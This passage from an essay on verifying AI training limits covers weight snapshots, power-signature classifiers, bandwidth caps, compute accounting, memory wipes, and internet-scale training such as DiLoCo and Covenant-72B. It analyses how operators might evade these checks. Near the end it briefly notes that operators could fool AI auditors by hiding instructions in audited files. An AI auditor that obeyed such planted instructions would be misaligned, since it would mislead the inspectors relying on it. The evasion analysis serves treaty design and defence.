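Reinforcement learning, a gradient method in everyday use, already weakens this defence for proof of learning, because the training data are the model's own attempts at tasks and do not exist until the run produces them. Shavit wrote in 2023 that he saw no obvious way to extend the commitment to this case. A developer could still commit to the tasks, the grader and the random seeds, and a verifier could repeat a sample of the attempts. But generating the attempts is inference, which chips do not always reproduce exactly, and a small difference early in an answer can change everything after it. This gap was minor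 when pretraining took nearly all the compute, but it is much larger for a model like Grok 4, which was trained with heavy use of reinforcement learning.

### Recognising training from outside the chip

Proof of learning requires access to a developer's most sensitive data, even if only inside a secure cluster. Workload classification avoids this by inferring what a chip is doing from signals such as its power use. It has often seemed close to ready, partly because the policy literature repeatedly cites a figure of 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives this as the accuracy of distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and warns that it may not hold for frontier AI in commercial data centres. Ansari describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training".

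The original experiment instead tested whether a classifier could name the neural network that each computing job was running. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, in which the classifier used seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings came from a public dataset from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the dataset contains 3,430 jobs that researchers ran on Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017, and labelled themselves. The jobs covered ten types of neural network, such as image classifiers and early language models.

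All 3,430 jobs were AI training, so the result doesn't show whether the method can tell training from inference or climate modelling. Nobody was trying to hide anything, either. The 95% result is therefore a poor basis for a treaty, though it is encouraging that different networks leave different traces in a chip's readings.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, from laptop cards to data-centre accelerators, using nine readings that the chips already provide once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they disguised training in ways new to the classifier, it detected 43–87% of the hardest cases.

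Even the 98.2% result would be a problem at scale, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. If that rate held in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference, about 300 of them would look like violators at any moment. The readings also come from software that the chip's owner controls, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that dependence by clamping a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and classified them with 97% accuracy on models that were not in the classifier's training data. Disguised training was harder to recognise. Their improved classifier caught at least 99% of it for three of the four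 disguises they tried, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

Both studies explain why training stands out by pointing to how gradient training works. Rahman and Tajdari say the backward pass makes training use roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. They regard this as a physical constraint that operators cannot avoid. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the easiest part of a training step to recognise is the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights. The update's speed probably depends on how fast the chip can move weights in and out of memory, so the processor is less busy and power use dips.

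A classifier that has learned these patterns may fail when the patterns change. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem because hardware, software and algorithms will keep changing. New examples can fix the problem, but if a method is secret, the verifier would not know about it or have samples of it.

A different design reduces the need for examples of training. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors get temporary access to the code on a data centre's chips, confirm that the work is permitted, and record its signature. Inspectors would then need only to check that the chips' signals still match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. His model learned only from permitted work (inference and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained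 training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes in a test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The signature check compares the work with the declaration, so a new training method does not automatically make it obsolete, but it does depend on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. That failure is obvious, but if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Every legitimate change in the work also requires a new recording, and therefore another code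 review. Kimpson used only a small model with 168 million weights on one chip, so the method still needs testing at realistic scale.

### Making training impractical

Verifiers could also arrange the hardware so that it can do inference but not large training runs. Scher and Thiergart thought limiting bandwidth was especially promising. Engineers would group chips into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods and the outside. Inspectors could check the equipment by eye and with cameras, without access to anyone's code.

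One example compares the network traffic needed for training and inference with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. During training, pods of 128 H100s each work on different data and then average their gradients. With one two-byte gradient number per weight, that comes to about 810 gigabytes per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, a pod only needs to take in and return text. If 16 chips handle 5,000 tokens a second, a full pod handles 40,000 a second, which at 17 bits per token is only 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic into and out of each pod as inference.

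Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart assumed that each technique could cut traffic a hundredfold, which would lower the training requirement to about 13 megabytes a second. They proposed a cap of 125 kilobytes a second. Text inference would just fit under it, while training with both techniques would run about a hundred times slower. Under the cap, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow brief periods of fast traffic, perhaps once every two days. Pods that generate images or video might need separate rules.

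Inference-only chips apply the same idea inside the processor. Companies such as Groq and Amazon, with its Inferentia line, already sell chips built mainly for inference, but Scher and Thiergart warn that users could easily adapt some of them for training. To reassure a verifier, manufacturers would have to make chips that are deliberately bad at training, which might take one to four years. Such chips could run in large numbers without constant supervision, but only if the designers have correctly identified what every form of training needs.

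A monitoring device would be a small secure processor sealed in a tamper-proof box with the accelerator, where it could watch what the accelerator does or restrict it. If the device relies on a list of operations typical of training, that list will go out of date, but a device that compares the contents of memory with the developer's declaration can keep working under another training method. Scher and Thiergart therefore count the general approach among the methods that should last, but not every version of it.

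### Evolution strategies as a test

Evolution strategies train a model using the scores of randomly altered copies of it, with no backward pass. They are a good test case because they already work for fine-tuning. Pretraining with them still takes far too much compute, so they would threaten checks on post-training first. No published study has tried these checks on them, so the effects have to be inferred from how each check works.

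Weight snapshots would still work, because the weights would still sit in memory and change with every update, and the chip would still record their hashes. But a snapshot might catch an altered copy instead of the main model. The developer would then have to show that the captured weights equal the main weights plus noise generated from a recorded seed. In some versions of the method, copies share most of their arithmetic, so the chip might hold the main weights once and the noise separately. The verifier could handle either case if the rules defined a valid explanation.

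Proof of learning would need a new definition of a step, because the verifier could no longer repeat a gradient calculation. Training would still be nearly deterministic, since the update formula gives only one new set of weights for the current weights, random seeds and scores. A record of the tasks, seeds and scores would take very little space. The verifier could use it to recalculate a whole update with little compute, then rerun a few of the copies to check their scores. In that respect an honest run might be easier to check than gradient training. The tolerance ε would need resetting, since a small difference in generated text can change a score. One of Shavit's ideas for testing a record is to check that the loss falls between checkpoints. The verifier would have to check for a rise in average scores instead, which is probably a noisier signal.

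Evolution strategies would remove the strongest physical argument for classifiers that distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari wrote that training could match the energy use of inference only by eliminating the weight update, which would stop the model from learning. Evolution strategies keep the update but drop the backward pass, so they use about as much computation per token as ordinary inference. They also avoid the large memory demands of backpropagation.

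Some evidence might remain, because the chip still has to add noise to the weights and later update them. Both steps move every weight through memory, much like the optimiser update that Gargiulo and Kulp found easy to recognise. Whether this memory traffic would stand out among long stretches of text generation is unknown, because the training in their recordings used gradients. The definition of a positive case would also need to change, since they and Kimpson count a recording as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step.

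The signature check is better suited to detecting other training methods, because it only needs to find a mismatch with the declared work. But the evidence for it also comes from gradient training, which differs from inference far more than evolution strategies do. A near-perfect score against backpropagation is therefore weak evidence that the check would detect a method made up mostly of inference.

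Bandwidth limits would fare worst. Pods would need to exchange only one score per copy instead of 405 billion gradient numbers, because each pod could regenerate the noise from shared seeds. Even with thousands of copies, this would take far less traffic than ordinary inference. Lowering the cap would not help, because any cap that lets text through would also let the scores through. Scher and Thiergart anticipated that limits could become ineffective if training needed less traffic between pods than inference. The cap would still slow gradient pretraining, as they designed it to do.

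Whether an inference-only chip prevents training depends on what the manufacturer removed. A chip that just lacks support for the backward pass could still run every model copy that evolution strategies need. A chip that accepts only approved weights, and cannot alter them, would block both gradient training and evolution strategies, because any way of training a network has to change its weights. The restriction would also block harmless fine-tuning, and engineers would have to enforce it against owners with full physical access to the chip.

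| Check | Feature of gradient training it uses | Condition if that feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Weights sit in memory and change at every step | Still works for evolution strategies, with new rules for explaining altered copies |
| Proof of learning | The current weights, data and settings determine the next weights | Needs a new definition of a step and a new tolerance |
| Advance commitment to training data | The developer can fix the data before the run | Already weak for reinforcement learning |
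| Classifier trained on examples | Extra energy for the backward pass, and a visible optimiser update | Loses the energy evidence, and needs new examples to find what remains |
| Signature check | None directly, since it compares chips with declared work | Survives in principle, but untested on training that resembles inference |
| Bandwidth limits | Pods exchange gradients | Fails against evolution strategies |
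| Inference-only chips | Training needs a backward pass | Fails unless the chip also prevents changes to the weights |
| Monitoring device beside the chip | Lists of operations typical of training, in some designs | Lists need rewriting, while comparison with declared work can continue |

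## Which checks would work on any kind of workload?

A verifier would not have to recognise training if it could account for everything the chips did. Suppose a company declares every job its cluster ran, and the verifier confirms that the declarations are true and that the jobs add up to nearly all the work the chips could have done. The chips would then have had almost no capacity left for an illegal run, whether it used gradient descent, evolution strategies or an unpublished method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the burden of proving a negative among the challenges for AI agreements. Accounting for the chips' work would help with this, because a company can't show directly that it never trained a secret model, but it can show what its chips were doing instead.

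Researchers built prototypes for several parts of such a system in 2025 and 2026. None is ready to deploy, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey from 1 December. David is not an expert and relied heavily on AI agents for the research.

### Rerunning a random sample

The operator keeps a record of every job, with its program, inputs and outputs, and gives the verifier a hash of each record. The hashes don't reveal what the records contain, but they let the verifier detect any later changes. The verifier picks records at random and has the work rerun. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if 0.1% are false, it takes 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

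These odds don't depend on the total number of records, so a bigger cluster needs no more checks to reach the same percentage. That is an advantage over Shavit's chip inspections, whose number grows with the world's stock of chips. But 0.1% of a bigger cluster's work is more compute. On 200,000 H100s running at full speed for a month, it is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. To rule out a violation as small as that limit, the verifier would need about 15,500 checks a month, if every record covers the same amount of compute. Those checks would still cover only a tiny share of the cluster's work.

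Rerunning works for any program, because the verifier needs only the code and the data. Proof of learning also reruns samples, but each sample must be a stretch of gradient steps.

### Getting the same answer twice

Chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation because they add many numbers in parallel and round after each addition, so a different order of adding can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable. Language models gave results identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same: the chip type, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the way the model was split across chips, and the batch size (how many requests a chip handles together). Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, and an operator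 can log it as one whole number per pass.

True randomness appeared only in some routines for models with weights compressed to integers, in which partial sums arrive in an unpredictable order. One such model, a version of Qwen 3 8B, became reproducible with a different routine.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of the output of four Nvidia accelerators, so a verifier does not need the same chips as the operator. The program is a slow proof of concept. The experiments cover language-model inference on Nvidia hardware, so other kinds of work and other makers' chips would need their own tests.

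Exact matches matter because an operator can hide data in any difference that the verifier tolerates. The approximate checks available before *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could let through about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving text at full capacity could use that to leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

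### Whose chips do the rerunning?

The verifier won't trust a result from the operator's chips, and the operator won't put its weights and customer data on the verifier's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that doesn't need hardware both sides trust. It would use at least three small clusters inside the operator's own data centre, cut off from the outside world. The operator would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All of them would rerun the same sampled work, and a verdict would be sent out only if their results agreed. Glass splitters on the outgoing fibre would give both sides the same signal, so the operator could see that nothing else got out.

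Modern accelerators are too complex for anyone to be sure they have no hidden flaws. In this design, each party therefore controls an ordinary accelerator through a very simple device that the party trusts. The device passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so the accelerator cannot fake a match.

These clusters have been proposed but not built, and a flawed one would be dangerous. Cankaya notes that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter, because the verifier's machines would be processing the operator's secrets.

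Zero-knowledge proofs could make the room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the operator could prove that a declared model produced a declared answer while keeping the model's weights private. These proofs used to take too much computation to be practical. *Verde* (2025) put the requirement at no less than 10,000 times the computation of running the program.

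In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. One H100 proved 110 tokens a second, so it could prove 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. Checking one such answer took 17 seconds.

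Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle to sampling inference. But the prototype covers inference on only one kind of model, and Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formally proved protocol and working code all match. Checking a new training method with proofs would require a proof system that can handle it, while checking it by rerunning requires only the program.

### Recording everything that goes in and out

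Sampling can expose false records, but it can't detect a job that the operator never recorded. The fingerprinting paper, from June 2026, addresses this by checking everything that leaves the cluster. A device on every external link hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic itself. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator must produce the data and show which declared job it came from. Output that could not have come from any declared job is evidence of cheating.

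An operator could also hide messages in the spare fields of network packets or in their timing. To prevent this, the device overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They think the design could scale to more than 100,000 accelerators using commercial parts, and that storage would be a negligible share of a data centre's cost.

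The device limits what can leave a cluster and cannot detect what happens inside. A secretly trained model could stay where it was and send out short answers, which take far less data than its weights. The designers leave several other problems to other measures:

- signals by radio or over the power lines
- messages hidden in the traffic coming in, such as users' prompts
- whether the declared work was legal

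They have tested a software simulation but no hardware.

### Proving that memory is empty

A hidden model also has to be stored somewhere, so a verifier can ask the operator to overwrite all of a machine's memory and prove it. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The verifier sends a short seed, which the machine uses to calculate enough random-looking values to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and sets a strict time limit for the reply. A machine that kept a secret model would not have room for all the values.

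It could still cheat by recalculating a missing value when asked. To make that too slow, each value depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

L(n) is the value at point n in a chain of calculations, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier points that L(n) depends on, and ‖ means joining values. The wipe is secure if a cheater can't compute enough hashes before the deadline to rebuild a value. In Amodo's tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within the assumed one-millisecond limit, so the designers made every value in the main memory require at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

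The first version of the calculation would have needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Splitting memory into small chunks made it much faster, and Amodo now estimates 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting its disks. Writing to the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. All machines that can exchange data must be wiped together, or an operator could move a hidden model from one to another. Amodo expects that less than one gigabyte will be impossible to wipe, mostly because the operating system and drivers need it.

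### How complete must the accounting be?

Compute accounting compares the declared work with the cluster's capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic sum for a cloud customer:

compute = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The weak point is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, because it usually comes from the operator's own logs. A customer can also split work among several cloud providers, who would then have to share records. A stronger version of the check reruns a sample of the declared work, measures the chip time and memory it needs, and compares the total with what the cluster has.

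Power sensors help find leftover capacity, but Kimpson's monitor of permitted work was easy to sabotage. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set its alarm threshold made it miss every period of a run that trained in the time left over from inference. It still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. The method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) needs no special hardware and uses timed cryptographic puzzles to infer whether a chip is busy with large-scale work.

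A small amount of hidden compute may be enough to continue training under an agreement that allows only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that hides 5% of its chips at secret sites. The developer uses its declared chips to generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and the secret chips to update the model. Only about 1% of the attempts would get past a leaky check, but the author expects that to be enough, since most attempts teach the model little. New weights would have to come back through a slow link. Sending a three-gigabyte part of the model at 100 kilobytes a second would take about eight hours, a delay the author thinks reinforcement learning could tolerate. Existing verification prototypes would therefore hardly slow training, but the author estimates that any one of three stricter measures would slow it, at least with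 today's algorithms.

| Measure | Level needed | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for declared work | Over 95% of computation | Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that audits of company logs could limit error to about 6% |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for one GB200 tray, without disks |
| Rerunning outputs | Less than 0.01% of output can carry hidden data | Just under 0.5% with approximate matching; exact matching might remove it |

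These levels come from about a week of research and some judgement calls. The same essay cites evidence that reinforcement learning starts to work less well when it uses less than a sixteenth of the attempts, so allowing only a 1% leak might already slow training. Its author later became more optimistic that accounting for memory and rerunning outputs could work at short notice.

Whether accounting for 95% is enough also depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. The argument for 95% is that a developer that already has 5% of its chips hidden gains little from hiding another 5% of its work on declared chips. But 5% of 200,000 H100s is 10,000 chips, which could do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, 26 times the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. Accounting for 95% might slow a race between leading developers, but it would not enforce a low limit on training at a large company.

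A different training method would also affect the three measures differently. Memory wipes and limits on hidden output work by restricting communication, and evolution strategies need very little of it. With a population of 30 copies and four bytes per score, one update needs 120 bytes. A server limited to 100 kilobytes a second could send the scores in 12 seconds if 0.01% of its output could carry hidden data.

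Wipes would do little better, because the operator could rebuild the trained weights from the declared model and a list of seeds and scores. The list would take about 120 kilobytes for 1,000 updates. The chips would have to regenerate all the noise after every wipe, which would get slower as training went on. Nobody has tested this attack, and evolution strategies have so far worked well only for fine-tuning. Still, the attack suggests that compute accounting is the most general of the three checks, because it limits how much spare arithmetic the chips can do, whatever the arithmetic is for.

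### Switching chips off

Shutdown is the only check that assumes nothing about algorithms, because a chip without power can't train anything. It also needs the least new technology. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

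Governments could also shut down part of a data centre. Switching off chips that the declared work doesn't need would leave less capacity to account for. A current sensor might be enough to detect a chip that came back on, since Kimpson's monitor easily distinguished an idle H200 from one generating text. Like the other checks, a shutdown wouldn't cover chips the verifier doesn't know about.

### Cost and confidentiality

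Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The general checks might meet that target if they rely on small samples, but they require more from the operator than most checks designed around gradient training.

| Check | Main cost | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a sealed room | Three small clusters, guards and a few thousand reruns per audit | Verdicts only, unless the room leaks |
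| Zero-knowledge proofs | 72 to 94 times the original GPU time for each answer checked | Only that the statement is true |
| Traffic fingerprints | Devices on every outside link, and storage | Hashes |
| Memory wipes | Tens of minutes offline each time, or a day with disks | Only that memory was full of random data |
| Shutdown | Everything the chips would have produced | Nothing about the operator's work |
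| Power classifier | A sensor on each chip | Power readings |
| Power signatures of permitted work | A sensor on each chip, and a code review after every change | Power readings, and the code during reviews |
| Limits on bandwidth | Slow loading of new models | Nothing about the content |
| Proof of learning | Rerunning sampled training segments | Training data and weights, unless the rerun happens in a secure room |

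A power classifier or a bandwidth limit could still serve as a cheap early warning alongside other checks. Complete accounting would remain useful for longer, but the operator would have to keep sensitive records and accept guards, sealed rooms and isolated networks.

### Which declared work is forbidden?

Even perfect records show only what a company ran, and someone must still decide whether it was allowed. A new training method would make that decision harder. The verifier would no longer have to find the method in a power signal, but it would have to recognise it in declared code.

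Checks that work on any workload are easiest under an agreement that allows only inference from approved models. The verifier then just has to confirm that the weights still match the approved ones, whatever the training method.

Some ways of improving AI would still pass this check. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine search for better programs without changing the language model's weights. An approved model can also write training data for a different model at a secret site. In both cases the declared work is ordinary inference, and the verifier would have to read the text to learn the work's purpose. Cankaya considers the hidden use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect.

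Inference-only rules also stop all legitimate training. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on them. Checking that training stays within agreed limits would let some training continue, but it is harder, and the verifier would have to judge unfamiliar code. If a company declared a simulation of a million neurons, inspectors would have to decide whether it was neuroscience or a new way to train AI, and how much of its compute counted towards a limit.

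AI inspectors could do some of this reading. Researchers have built one on top of Claude that uses a chip's readings to classify its work as training or inference. Another design lets an AI auditor read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak. The operator could try to fool such auditors with instructions hidden in the files, and an auditor that often raised false alarms would cause political disputes.

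Stored records let inspectors recheck past workloads. If researchers publish a new training method in 2028, inspectors can search the 2027 records for it, provided the agreement requires operators to keep them that long. A cheat would therefore have to guess what future software will be able to detect. However, the forbidden model might already exist by the time inspectors find evidence of it.

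## Must large training runs happen in large, visible facilities?

The checks described so far apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. Inspectors have counted on finding the others because large runs have needed thousands of chips in one place, along with power lines and cooling equipment. The chips have been kept together because they have to communicate constantly during training, but since 2023 engineers have found ways for them to communicate much less.

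### Why have training chips needed fast links?

A large run usually trains several copies of a model at once, each on different data. The chips that share one copy exchange results at every layer of the network. The copies exchange gradients once per step so that they all receive the same update.

Traffic within a copy of the model is heavier than traffic between copies, and the design of the newest models has increased it. Most frontier models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the network's many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. The experts sit on different chips, so at every layer the chips must send each token to its experts and collect the results, then repeat the exchange when computing the gradient. A delay at one layer delays the whole training step. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, each of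 the 72 chips in a rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, but only 0.1 terabytes a second with chips outside the rack.

Traffic between copies is lighter, but still far too heavy for an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take some 5,000 years, because the run needs 235,000 updates and each would take about eight days to exchange.

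### Fewer and smaller exchanges

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between copies of the model but mostly doesn't change the traffic within each copy. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model while each device's data stays on that device.

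In DiLoCo, each of M groups of chips starts a round with the same weights and its own share of the data. It trains in the ordinary way for H steps without contacting the others. Then the groups combine their work:

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old is the set of weights every group started the round with, θₘ is group m's weights after its H steps, and Δ is the average change. OuterOpt is a second optimiser, which treats Δ as a gradient. If it only subtracted Δ from θ_old, the result would be the average of the groups' weights. Douillard and his colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next one. All the groups then start another round from θ_new.

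Because the groups exchange updates once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Some loss is hard to avoid, since the groups' weights drift apart in the meantime and averaging them discards part of what each group learned.

DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst at the end of each round, so the network links need enough bandwidth for that peak. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while training continues. When the values it sends are rounded to four bits, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

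SparseLoCo, also from 2025, shrinks the updates much further. In every block of 4,096 changes, each group sends only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. That takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at full precision. The group keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

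Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses a different problem, hardware failure. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for late groups. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, ordinary training spent 58% of the time on useful work, even with software that works around failures, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88%. The method also let two generations of Google's chips work on the same model.

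Large companies therefore have a reason other than avoiding inspection to adopt low-communication training. If it becomes normal inside big data centres, inspectors cannot treat infrequent communication between groups of chips as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for such savings when they set their proposed bandwidth cap.

### The largest runs over the internet

The largest known model trained over the internet is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants used SparseLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 steps. About 17 participants contributed to each round on average, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program scored participants by testing whether their updates lowered the model's loss, and the best updates went into the shared model.

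The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier runs over the internet and two models trained in conventional clusters. The FLOP figures are based on the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Connection between groups | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
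| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Conventional cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Conventional cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than the two conventional models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against 82.9% and 84.3%. The three models' developers used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links, but it suggests that the effect is modest. The two conventional models are also old. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

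### How much efficiency do these methods lose?

Slow links can waste compute by leaving chips idle, but this loss has become small. In the Covenant run, participants alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%.

Compute can also be less effective because the groups learn separately. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times the FLOP of a conventional run (1.5^4.4) to produce an equally good model. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from eight groups to more than a thousand times as many. By contrast, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*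 reports that training with eight groups matched ordinary training on models of up to nine billion weights, and that its results improved relative to ordinary training as the models got bigger.

A sixfold penalty would help a verifier, since a violator would have to run more chips, or run them for longer, to reach the same capability. But one year of algorithmic progress might cancel the penalty, because Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that progress is also about sixfold a year.

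Slow links hinder reinforcement learning less than pretraining, because separate machines can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect post-trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on more than 800 machines around the world. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. But the company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

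### Could internet training catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs distributed over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in such runs had grown roughly twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in five or six years.

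Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent this. It calculated that smaller updates alone could have supported a run with 64 times the compute of INTELLECT-1, though nobody has tested every combination of techniques at scale. The harder problem is assembling enough chips. Epoch AI looked at two other networks to judge how many people might contribute:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An AI network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, twice the EU's threshold.
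- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above every training ban in the treaty drafts.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but would probably not reach the frontier this decade. The comparisons show how much hardware people have pooled for other purposes, but not whether anyone would pool it for AI. Bitcoin miners, for example, earn money from their hardware.

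Newer evidence suggests that growth has slowed. The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's data for 2025 already ranged up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B raised the record only slightly, if at all. In late July 2026, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) still described it as the largest model trained this way. Brukhman supports decentralised training and so had reason to mention any larger one. At twentyfold yearly growth, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by then.

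But the frontier is also closer than Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B used. The gap in capability is much larger than this difference in compute alone would produce, because Anthropic's algorithms and post-training are also far better.

Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that training over the internet was not an immediate problem for regulators. That still seems right for rules aimed at frontier models, but it is less reassuring for rules with low compute limits. Covenant-72B used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft would ban training and nearly fifty times the level at which the draft would start monitoring. Inspectors could easily have learned about this run because its participants coordinated through a public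 blockchain, but they would have had to deal with dozens of participants instead of one company.

### Companies that link their own data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from a large company spreading one run over its own sites. Companies split runs mainly to find enough electricity. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

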